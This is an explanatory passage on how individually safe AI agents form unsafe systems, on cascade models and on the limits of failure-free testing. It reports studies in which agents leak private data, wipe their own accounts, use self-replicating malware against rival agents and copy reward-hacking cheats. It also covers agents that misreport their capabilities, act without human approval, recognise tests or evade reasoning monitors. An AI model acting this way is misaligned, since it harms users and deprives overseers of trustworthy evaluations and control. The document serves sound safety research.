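Extra parts can make a system less safe, because each brings its own ways to fail. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and a tenth of failures are explosions that destroy the plane. With four engines instead of two, the plane is less likely to lose all power but more likely to have an explosion. The overall chance of disaster is about 3.9% with four engines and 2.8% with two. Boeing used the same reasoning about its far more reliable engines to argue that the 777 is safer with two. Likewise, if any AI agent with access to a company's bank account could empty it, adding a second such agent gives an attacker another target.

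### What studies of AI agents have found

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of failures in systems where several agents work together. It covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven such systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first studied about 150 of the records, from which the team drew up MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure. A language model then applied the list to the full set, with 94% accuracy on a sample that human experts had also labelled.

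The seven systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. Cemri and colleagues classed about 44% of the failures as system design problems, such as repeating steps or not noticing that a task was finished, and the rest as poor coordination or poor checking. In one run, an agent had the required username format but did not pass it on to the agent supervising it. The supervisor did not request it, and the logins kept failing.

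A single agent can also repeat a step, so these percentages do not measure how much harm comes from combining agents. A smaller test by Cemri and colleagues is better evidence. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, one agent could end a discussion before the agent playing chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4% without using a better model.

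Cemri and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, and today's models are far more capable. But *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The study covered more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had documents that the others could not see. The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. When a group accepts a false report like this, none of its agents tries the task again.

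One unreliable agent can spoil the work of a whole group unless the surrounding system checks its claims. Shekkizhar and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose failures, so their results don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. The results still show that high scores can hide failures, since an agent may produce a correct final document while leaking confidential information along the way.

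Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) took a less controlled approach in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The team found at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven case studies.

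In one case, an agent refused to give a researcher the Social Security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number and bank account and medical details. The agent might have passed separate tests of protecting Social Security numbers and forwarding email, but the leak came from the combination of the two abilities.

Another agent agreed to keep a researcher's password secret. The researcher then pressed it to delete the email containing the password, but the agent had no tool for deleting single emails. It offered to reset its email account instead, the researcher agreed, and it wiped its email settings. The agent lost access to its email, but the message was still in the provider's mailbox.

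Shapira and colleagues showed that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but did not estimate how often they occur. The agents resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge emails, and parts of the software were faulty during the study. Most of the clearest cases involved a single agent, its tools and the people who wrote to it, so safe parts can combine unsafely within one agent as well as between several.

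### Safe members, unsafe groups

A group of agents can do harm even if each one does what its user wants. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with games that set individual interests against those of the group. In one, each player has one unit and can keep it or put it in a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with two units, and if nobody does, each keeps one. But a player who contributes gets back only half of their own unit in a group of four, and about 3% of it in a group of 64.

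The researchers had three language models write 9,216 strategies for three such games, telling them to be selfish in half and to favour the group in the other half. They ran the strategies in groups of up to 256, then separately simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earned others more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly.

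No strategy malfunctioned, so a developer who inspected any one of them might have found nothing to fix. But the result depends on strong assumptions. The players were anonymous and could not communicate, and the researchers chose small models and asked for the selfish strategies. The researchers say that such pressures push toward this outcome, but they do not forecast it. They also mention a real case with the same structure, in which AI web crawlers competing for training data overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some offline.

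Conflict between agents can also make a system unsafe. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents sharing a codebase were told to convert it into different programming languages. Each task was harmless on its own, but the agents often tried to stop each other, and some resorted to self-replicating malware.

#### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible. In its model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. The human knows what the action is worth but sometimes chooses badly. Waiting lets the human stop a harmful action but also lets them block a good one, so an agent waits if it is unsure enough about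 the action's value.

The paper gives an exact condition for an agent whose belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent waits as long as μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, where β measures how erratic the human's choices are. If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. On its own, each agent would wait, because 0.48 is below 0.5. But if both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%, and the profit is an average weighted by those shares. If the second agent acts and the first waits, the manager may run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent can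 dilute that loss by acting, so it expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from waiting.

The second agent also does better by acting if the first acts. An outcome is stable if neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice, and the only stable outcome here is that both launch their campaigns without approval. Yet each agent expected about 0.4 if both waited.

This example is finely balanced because 0.48 is close to the threshold, but Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same effect with many other ways of combining two actions. In an earlier version of the paper, two countries' cyber-defence systems each gain 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on what each system predicts the other will do.

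This is a proof about idealised agents that decide at the same moment, cannot communicate, do not learn from each other and can override the human's off switch. If a company puts the switch outside the agents' control, they have to wait even if they would rather not, which is a good reason to do so.

### When safe parts do add up

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, however many there are, if the value of several actions together is just the sum of their separate values. One agent's action then doesn't change the value of another's, so each agent keeps its own reasons for waiting. The group can stop being corrigible if the combined value differs even slightly from that sum. For example, if acting together adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own action now expects 0.55 and stops waiting.

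Engineers can often design a system so that its parts affect each other only in a few known ways. Aircraft makers put engines in casings strong enough to contain broken fan blades, and they run the in-flight entertainment and the flight controls on separate computers. Software engineers can go further and prove that a limit holds whatever the other parts do.

The five customer service agents show how such a proof works. Suppose they cannot pay customers directly and must send each request to a small payment program. The program keeps a total for each customer, starting at zero, and refuses any request that would take the total above $150. The total is therefore within the limit at the start and after every payment. This proof holds for any number of agents, including any that an attacker controls, so nobody needs to test combinations of them.

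However, the proof depends on assumptions about everything around the program. Every payment has to go through it. It has to finish one request before starting the next, or two requests could both read the old total and both succeed. It has to detect when one customer has opened two accounts. And $150 has to be the right limit. As Li and colleagues point out, formal verification gives guarantees only relative to a specification and a model of the environment. Engineers need separate evidence that the specification matches what people want and that the model matches the conditions in which the system will run.

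Such assumptions can fail in ways that look obvious afterwards. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upwards because of a faulty accelerometer, a device that measures changes in motion. The accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would send out zero volts. This one sent out a high voltage, which the computer misinterpreted. There are also two designs of the Boeing 747-400 because American and European regulators disagreed about what "separation" meant in an identically worded rule on backup wiring. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also wrongly assumed that its agents were isolated.

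Strict limits also make agents less useful, since agents are useful partly because they can discuss a problem that nobody planned for. A program that accepts only a customer number and an amount is easy to reason about, but it doesn't allow that kind of discussion. If a company lets agents exchange free text, it gives up much of what made the proof possible.

The assumptions become harder to enforce when several organisations are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. An organisation can impose controls on the whole system only in the first case. A retailer can prove that its own program will never credit a customer more than $150,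 but it cannot inspect its suppliers' agents or prove what they will do with the messages it sends them.

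## How small errors about a system become large errors in the forecast

A retailer that can't inspect its suppliers' agents can still try to forecast how far a mistake would spread among them, but it has to estimate how many other agents each failing agent causes to fail, on average. A rough estimate is good enough if that number is well below one. But if it is close to one, a 3% error can double the predicted damage, or turn a forecast of limited damage into one with no limit.

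### A simple model of cascades

A cascade is a sequence in which each failure sets off further failures. In the simplest model, a branching process, each failure directly causes R others on average. Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number of a disease. If R is 0.5, 100 failures cause about 50 more, those cause about 25, and so on, for a total of about 200, or two for each of the original 100. The expected total from one failure, including itself, is 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on, which equals 1/(1−R) if R is below 1.

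| Measured R | Expected total from one failure | Expected total if R is really 3% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 100 | No limit |

When R is 0.5, the error barely changes the total. When R is 0.95, the same error more than doubles the total, and when R is 0.99, it pushes R above 1, so the total grows without limit.

Even then, most cascades die out. Suppose R is 1.05 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events with a constant average rate. About 9% of initial failures then grow without limit. In practice, a growing cascade stops as fewer agents are left to affect. Among 10,000 agents that mix at random and can each fail only once, it would reach roughly 900.

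*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the model to AI agents that create helper agents, which can create helpers of their own. The paper counts only the helpers that inherit the authority to act, because the others work in a sandbox. If each agent with authority creates four helpers and each helper has a 20% chance of inheriting it, R is 0.8 and the expected number of agents with authority is five. At 24%, the expected number is 25. A developer who assigns these permissions can choose R, but for most kinds of failure forecasters have to estimate it.

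### Thresholds and networks

The branching model assumes that a failure has the same effect whatever else has failed. Often it doesn't, since an agent might ignore a strange claim from one colleague but accept it from three. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied a network whose members each switch on when at least a certain fraction of their neighbours have. If the threshold is 18%, one neighbour is enough to tip a member with five neighbours (20%), but a member with six needs two, because one in six is only about 17%. A small shock can spread widely only if enough of the easily tipped members are connected to each other.

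Adding links to such a network first makes large cascades possible and then prevents them. With very few links, a cascade soon runs out of paths, and with very many, most members have too many neighbours for any single one to tip them. Near this upper limit, almost every cascade dies out immediately, but a rare one takes over nearly the whole network. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 members with an average of 6.14 neighbours each. Only one produced a large cascade, which spread through the entire system even though the shock that started it was no different from those in the other 999 trials.

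Failures can also pass back and forth between two networks that depend on each other. Power stations may need a communications network to control them, while the communications network needs electricity. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this in 2010, citing a 2003 blackout in Italy. In their simplest case, the links are random and each node has four on average. A single network of this kind keeps a large connected part until about 75% of its nodes have failed. Two interdependent networks collapse when about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail, and the working share of the system drops abruptly from almost a third to zero. An engineer who expects 38% of the nodes to fail, when the true figure is 40%, will therefore predict that part of the system keeps working when all of it fails.

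### Chains of contracts

Economists have studied how measurement errors grow in networks of banks. If a bank fails, its creditors recover only part of what they lent, and their losses may cause losses for their own creditors. Suppose a regulator's estimate of the share of a loss that each bank passes on is 10% too high. After one link the forecast loss is 10% too high, but after ten links it is 2.6 times the true figure (1.1 to the power of 10). The same arithmetic applies to a chain of AI agents that pass on each other's mistakes.

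In *The price of complexity in financial networks*, Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues (2016) worked out how small errors affect estimates of the probability of a systemic default, the failure of the banking system as a whole. FINEXUS, the lead author's research centre, explains in its summary, *PNAS Publication* (2016), that uncertainty about recovery rates and other terms multiplies along chains of connected banks, so more chains and longer ones make the estimate less certain. Even a regulator who knows about every contract can get the probability badly wrong because of small errors in most of the relevant figures. FINEXUS notes that the network's complexity would not matter if everyone could anticipate the losses exactly.

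Hemenway and Khanna (2015), in *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks*, modeled a network of institutions that own shares of one another. They found that if most of an institution's shares belong to others in the network, estimating its value can require almost perfect information about every shareholding in the system. Even with perfect information, working out how many failures a small shock could cause may take an impractical amount of computation. This last result concerns the hardest cases, and a real network may be easier to analyze.

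### Speed

R also depends on how quickly people respond. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats misbehaviour among AI agents as an epidemic. In its simplest model, R is the product of how often a misbehaving agent contacts others, how likely each of them is to copy it, and how long it continues before it corrects itself or someone stops it. Suppose it contacts six agents an hour and 30% copy it. If staff stop each misbehaving agent after 30 minutes, R is 0.9 and the cascade dies out, but if they take 35 minutes, R is 1.05 and the cascade can grow. The faster the failure spreads, the less time staff have, and if the agents contact each other every few seconds, no human can respond in time.

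In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, a large trader began selling 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm. The trader's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the trading volume and made the original program sell faster.

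In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures lost over 5% in less than five minutes, and the fall stopped only after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. By then the disruption had reached individual shares, some of which traded for a penny. An earlier, partly manual sale of the same size by the same trader had taken more than five hours. The large order did not cause the crash by itself, but the program's speed allowed it to interact with other programs before anyone understood what was happening.

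The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and it was incomplete. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

### Experiments on AI agents

A low failure rate among agents working alone doesn't mean that R is low. Wu and colleagues tested agents running on four versions of language models in 20 simulated office and technical tasks. The agents did something harmful in 0–5% of ordinary tasks. But when they took over jobs in which another agent had been about to carry out a forbidden action, and were told only to continue, they carried it out in 40–95% of cases. Three of the four versions were considerably more likely to do this than to obey a direct request for the same harm.

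The experiment measures only one part of R. The agents received records from a modified model rather than from a natural failure, and the researchers didn't test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on. The sample was also small. As Wu and colleagues point out, an agent that does no harm in 20 tasks could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents copy each other's cheating, in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would always fail. Agents had instructions to report any faulty test and not to write code just to pass it. When they worked alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every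 cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still copied it.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

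The paper gives no estimate of R. Multiplying six neighbours by 44% gives about 2.6, but this figure is unreliable because some agents had several cheating neighbours and some would have cheated anyway. In the first round, only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat, yet about 21 of the 191 other agents (11%) cheated, so most of them must have had another reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, which suggests one such reason. All the agents in the networks also ran on the same model, so some may have cheated together because of a common-cause failure. Vaid's smaller experiments, which varied only what agents saw, show that cheating can spread, but the network figures mix this spread with other causes.

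R would also vary greatly between settings and with small changes in wording. On another problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. With no teammates' work to look at, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but 30 of 68 did after reading one sentence explaining that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

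Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating if they warn others early enough. Their warnings held cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Paglieri and colleagues saw a related problem in their 2026 case study of cheating and whistleblowing in research swarms, which are large groups of agents doing research together. According to Vaid, some of these agents reported a cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

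In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that make agents pass them on. They estimate that such an idea will tend to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infecting one of them. If p is 16%, the threshold is just over six agents. However, many of the ideas weakened or changed as they passed between agents, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited. Their work suggests that R, the average number of agents each infected agent infects, is often low for this kind of failure, and that developers can lower it further with little effort.

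### What remains predictable

The overall pattern of cascades may be predictable even when a single cascade is not. In the branching model with a Poisson distribution and R at 0.95, the average cascade contains 20 failures, but about 39% of cascades stop after the first failure and more than half contain no more than two. The average is much higher because a few cascades are very large, and the standard deviation is about 87. Nobody can predict which initial failure will start a large cascade. But over 10,000 separate cascades, the average will probably fall between 18 and 22, so an insurer could set a premium much as Knight's champagne producer allows for burst bottles.

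Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 language-model agents deciding whether to share a political post. They had already asked the model whether it would share each post in many different situations, such as when two of an agent's ten contacts had shared it, and repeated each question 200 times. From these answers they predicted the average size of the cascades quite accurately, including roughly how many initial sharers a post needed to spread through most of the network.

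An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so. When 20 of its 100 contacts had, which is the same fraction, it shared the post 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Forecasts based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared a post were often badly wrong. The researchers had to make about two million queries per post to avoid this error.

Their equations also contain a version of 1/(1−R), so errors grow most near the tipping point. Close to that point, individual runs either took off or did not, even when the average was predictable. A company with only one network will experience a single run, so a predictable average helps it little. The agents were also unusually simple. They all ran on one small model, had no memory and saw only the post and a count of their contacts. Agents that remember earlier conversations or argue with each other would be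 harder to measure.

### What it would take to estimate R

To estimate R for a system of agents, a company has to know which failures caused which others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) shows how part of this could work, using message logs to reconstruct which agents could have influenced each other and each agent's output to judge whether that agent had accepted a false claim. The logs must cover every route between agents, including unintended ones. Wu and colleagues found that a popular tool for testing coding agents put supposedly separate runs on a shared network by default, and the researchers passed data from one run to another.

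Even complete logs may not show what caused a failure. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that observation alone does not separate possible causes such as similarities between models, the design of the platform and human intervention. They propose changing one feature at a time to see whether the pattern changes. For example, a company could hide the agents' work from each other in half of its test runs. If just as many agents fail in those runs, the failures probably have a shared cause and are not spreading from agent to agent.

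The company also needs to trace the effects of about 4,300 failures to measure R to within 3% with 95% confidence, if R is close to 1 and the spread follows the Poisson pattern. It would need more if a few agents do most of the spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found this in simulated attacks, where 43% of infected agents infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of the infections. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face could provide some of the data, but only if investigators can tell whom each agent was following.

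Finally, the company has to record how often failures begin without outside influence and how long each lasts before someone corrects it. Wu and colleagues say that all these measurements must come from the same deployment. The measurements also go out of date. If one added sentence can raise the share of agents that cheat from 6% to 44%, a company that changes its agents' instructions can no longer rely on its old estimate of R.

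## What failure-free testing can and cannot show

To measure R, a company needs thousands of failures to trace, and before release it may have none. Its main evidence is then a record of tests without failures. This record puts an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail, but the limit is loose for a system that people will use millions of times, and it holds only while conditions stay as they were in the tests.

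### The rule of three

Suppose an AI agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after such a record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for p. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

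| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

An agent that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail 300 times a day once people use it a million times a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero. But an agent that fails 100 times a day at that level of use would have a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so a clean record is weak evidence against even that rate. Failures may also set off other failures. If each one directly causes an average of 0.9 more (R = 0.9), 300 initial failures would lead to a total of about 3,000.

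The rule also depends on what counts as a run. When the harm comes from agents affecting each other, one run is a trial of the whole group. A company that puts 10,000 agents in one shared environment and sees no trouble has one clean run, not 10,000. After a single clean run, the upper limit on the failure rate is 95%.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. Regulators want an aircraft's critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a single computer would have to run for three times that long without a failure to establish the rate at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such a low failure rate. In their main example,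 which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight, a single computer would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing ten computers at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114,155 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed faults as they appeared. Butler and Finelli used data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If it kept improving at that pace, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability goal, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

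*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a formula for the chance that a program will keep running without failure, given its record so far. For someone who starts with no other knowledge of the program, the chance of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without failure, is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, its owner would need to have seen 19,000 hours without failure.

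People usually do have other knowledge, such as how well the developer's earlier products worked, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this evidence would have to be very strong. Someone who wants to conclude that the typical time to failure is a million hours, but tests for only a thousand, must essentially have believed it before the test began. A developer's record rarely justifies such a belief. If all n of its earlier products were reliable enough, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four reliable products, that is five in six. This is probably too high, because it assumes the new product is like the old ones.

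Unlike the aircraft engineers of 1993, AI developers can run many copies of a program at once. A million copies would accumulate a billion hours of testing in six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. A second language model often marks the work of AI agents, so a billion hours of testing could include many failures that the marker missed.

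### Failures of a new kind

The rule of three estimates an upper limit on how often a system fails, but a company may also want to know how many of the system's future failures will be of kinds it has never seen. It can estimate this from a log of past failures, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while working on German ciphers during the Second World War.

Suppose the log contains 200 failures, and 14 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 14/200, or 7%. If the log were shuffled, the last entry would be of a kind not seen earlier in the log only if it was one of those 14, which has a probability of 7%. Almost the same reasoning applies to the next real failure, which follows 200 entries instead of 199. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the formal version,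 in which the estimate is very close to the true chance on average if the entries are independent.

The company can also restrict the estimate to failures it cares about, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) does for any chosen set of "interesting" items. If three of the 14 were severe, about 1.5% of the next failures should be both severe and new.

Statistics can rarely put a number on the unknown. They can here, but the number is uncertain. A similar log could easily have contained 10 or 18 one-off failures, which would put the estimate at 5% or 9%. The estimate also depends on how staff sort the failures. If they describe each one in enough detail, every failure is unique and the estimate is 100%. Cascades also distort the estimate because their entries aren't independent. If 150 of the 200 entries are copies of one failure that spread, the log contains only 51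 separate failures, and the estimate rises to at least 27%. The new kind of failure that matters most is a severe one, and it may be so rare that 1.5% is far too high or far too low for it.

### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that the program will be used in conditions like those of the test. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to use measurements from one environment to predict reliability in another. With AI agents, the program changes as well as the environment.

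#### Updates and new connections

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*, and announced GPT-6.2 Astra in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A clean record for one model is weak evidence about the next unless the two behave alike, and often they don't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several OpenAI models misbehaved in real use. Per 100,000 responses, extremist content appeared 0.1 times with GPT-5, 2.0 times with GPT-5.1, 0.8 times with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 times with GPT-5.4. These rates are low and partly reflect chance, but a company that relied on GPT-5's record would have badly underestimated the rates for its successors.

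Even an update meant to repair a fault can mean that failure-free testing has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, with no limit to how much worse. They saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time.

A new connection can make a model's past test results unreliable, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Wu and colleagues found that agents that rarely do harm alone may often do it when they take over from an agent that was about to break a rule, and no number of failure-free tests of an agent on its own would reveal this.

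#### Models that recognise tests

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The format often revealed the test, for example through an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

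A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so while taking it, and may not act differently if it does. There is some evidence that models do act differently when they recognise a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this Anthropic model, from September 2025, showed signs of recognising tests about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its good behaviour.

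Later models recognise tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, found more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding and another, that the new model is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He concludes that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. The system card's findings support the trend but not a prediction that strong. OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

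In the worst case, a model's behaviour in tests it recognises reveals nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. If it passes all 10,000 tests but recognises 99% of them, only the other 100 count as evidence. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 3%. At a million uses a day, that means up to 30,000 failures instead of 300. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the real loss of evidence is smaller, but they don't show how much smaller.

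### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Testing a model with real conversations can remove most of the clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, deleted the last reply and had the new model write a new one. GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

For three releases, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use. When a rate changed by at least half, the method got the direction right 84% of the time. Yet for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. It also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the predicted one.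 Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they say they have since addressed.

The method also can't find failures that are too rare for its sample. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of responses. Even that assumes their audit caught everything that appeared ten times or more. In a system used a million times a day, a failure just under that threshold could still happen almost 30 times a day.

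#### Extrapolation

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A prompt that gets a safe answer on one try might still get a dangerous answer one time in a million, and they measured this probability for each prompt. They then used the riskiest prompts in a small sample to predict how risky the riskiest prompts would be in a much larger one.

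For example, suppose the riskiest of 10 prompts gets a dangerous answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 100 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 1,000 prompts should then get a dangerous answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 10,000 about once in 60. A developer who had tested only 100 prompts, and had probably never seen a dangerous answer, would learn that one is likely once the system receives many more prompts.

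Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for events that had not happened in the sample, but the margin is wide, since a forecast of 30 failures could mean 3 or 300. The forecasts rest on the ten riskiest prompts, so an unlucky sample can distort them. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular service handles billions of requests. They also assumed that later prompts would be of the same kind as earlier ones, but attackers have good reason to send different kinds.

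#### Sampling from a worse model

Another approach, importance sampling, is to alter a model so that it often gives harmful answers, then correct for the change. Researchers weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. A thousand samples from the altered model then yield about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method for prompts for which it may take 10,000 or more ordinary samples to get one harmful answer.

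The method can fail if the altered model rarely gives some harmful answer that the original does give. The sample will usually miss that answer, and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally the sample will include it with an enormous weight, and the estimate will be far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by sampling only from the original model and shifting effort towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for the rare event.

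These methods let developers learn much more before release. But a researcher has to describe a failure before estimating its probability, and the methods estimate what one model will write, not how several connected agents will affect each other. They would help a retailer estimate how often its refund agent pays a fraudster, but they wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on what a supplier's agent does with the refund agent's messages.

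### How aviation became reliable

Jetliners look like a counterexample to this. Nobody could test them for a billion hours before they carried passengers, yet their critical systems turned out to be about that reliable. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer accepts that regulators' predictions were mostly right, but argues that regulators made them by looking at how earlier aircraft had performed and checking that the new one had changed very little. On this view, the predictions did not come from tests, even though the official method is to test the parts and then calculate the reliability of the whole.

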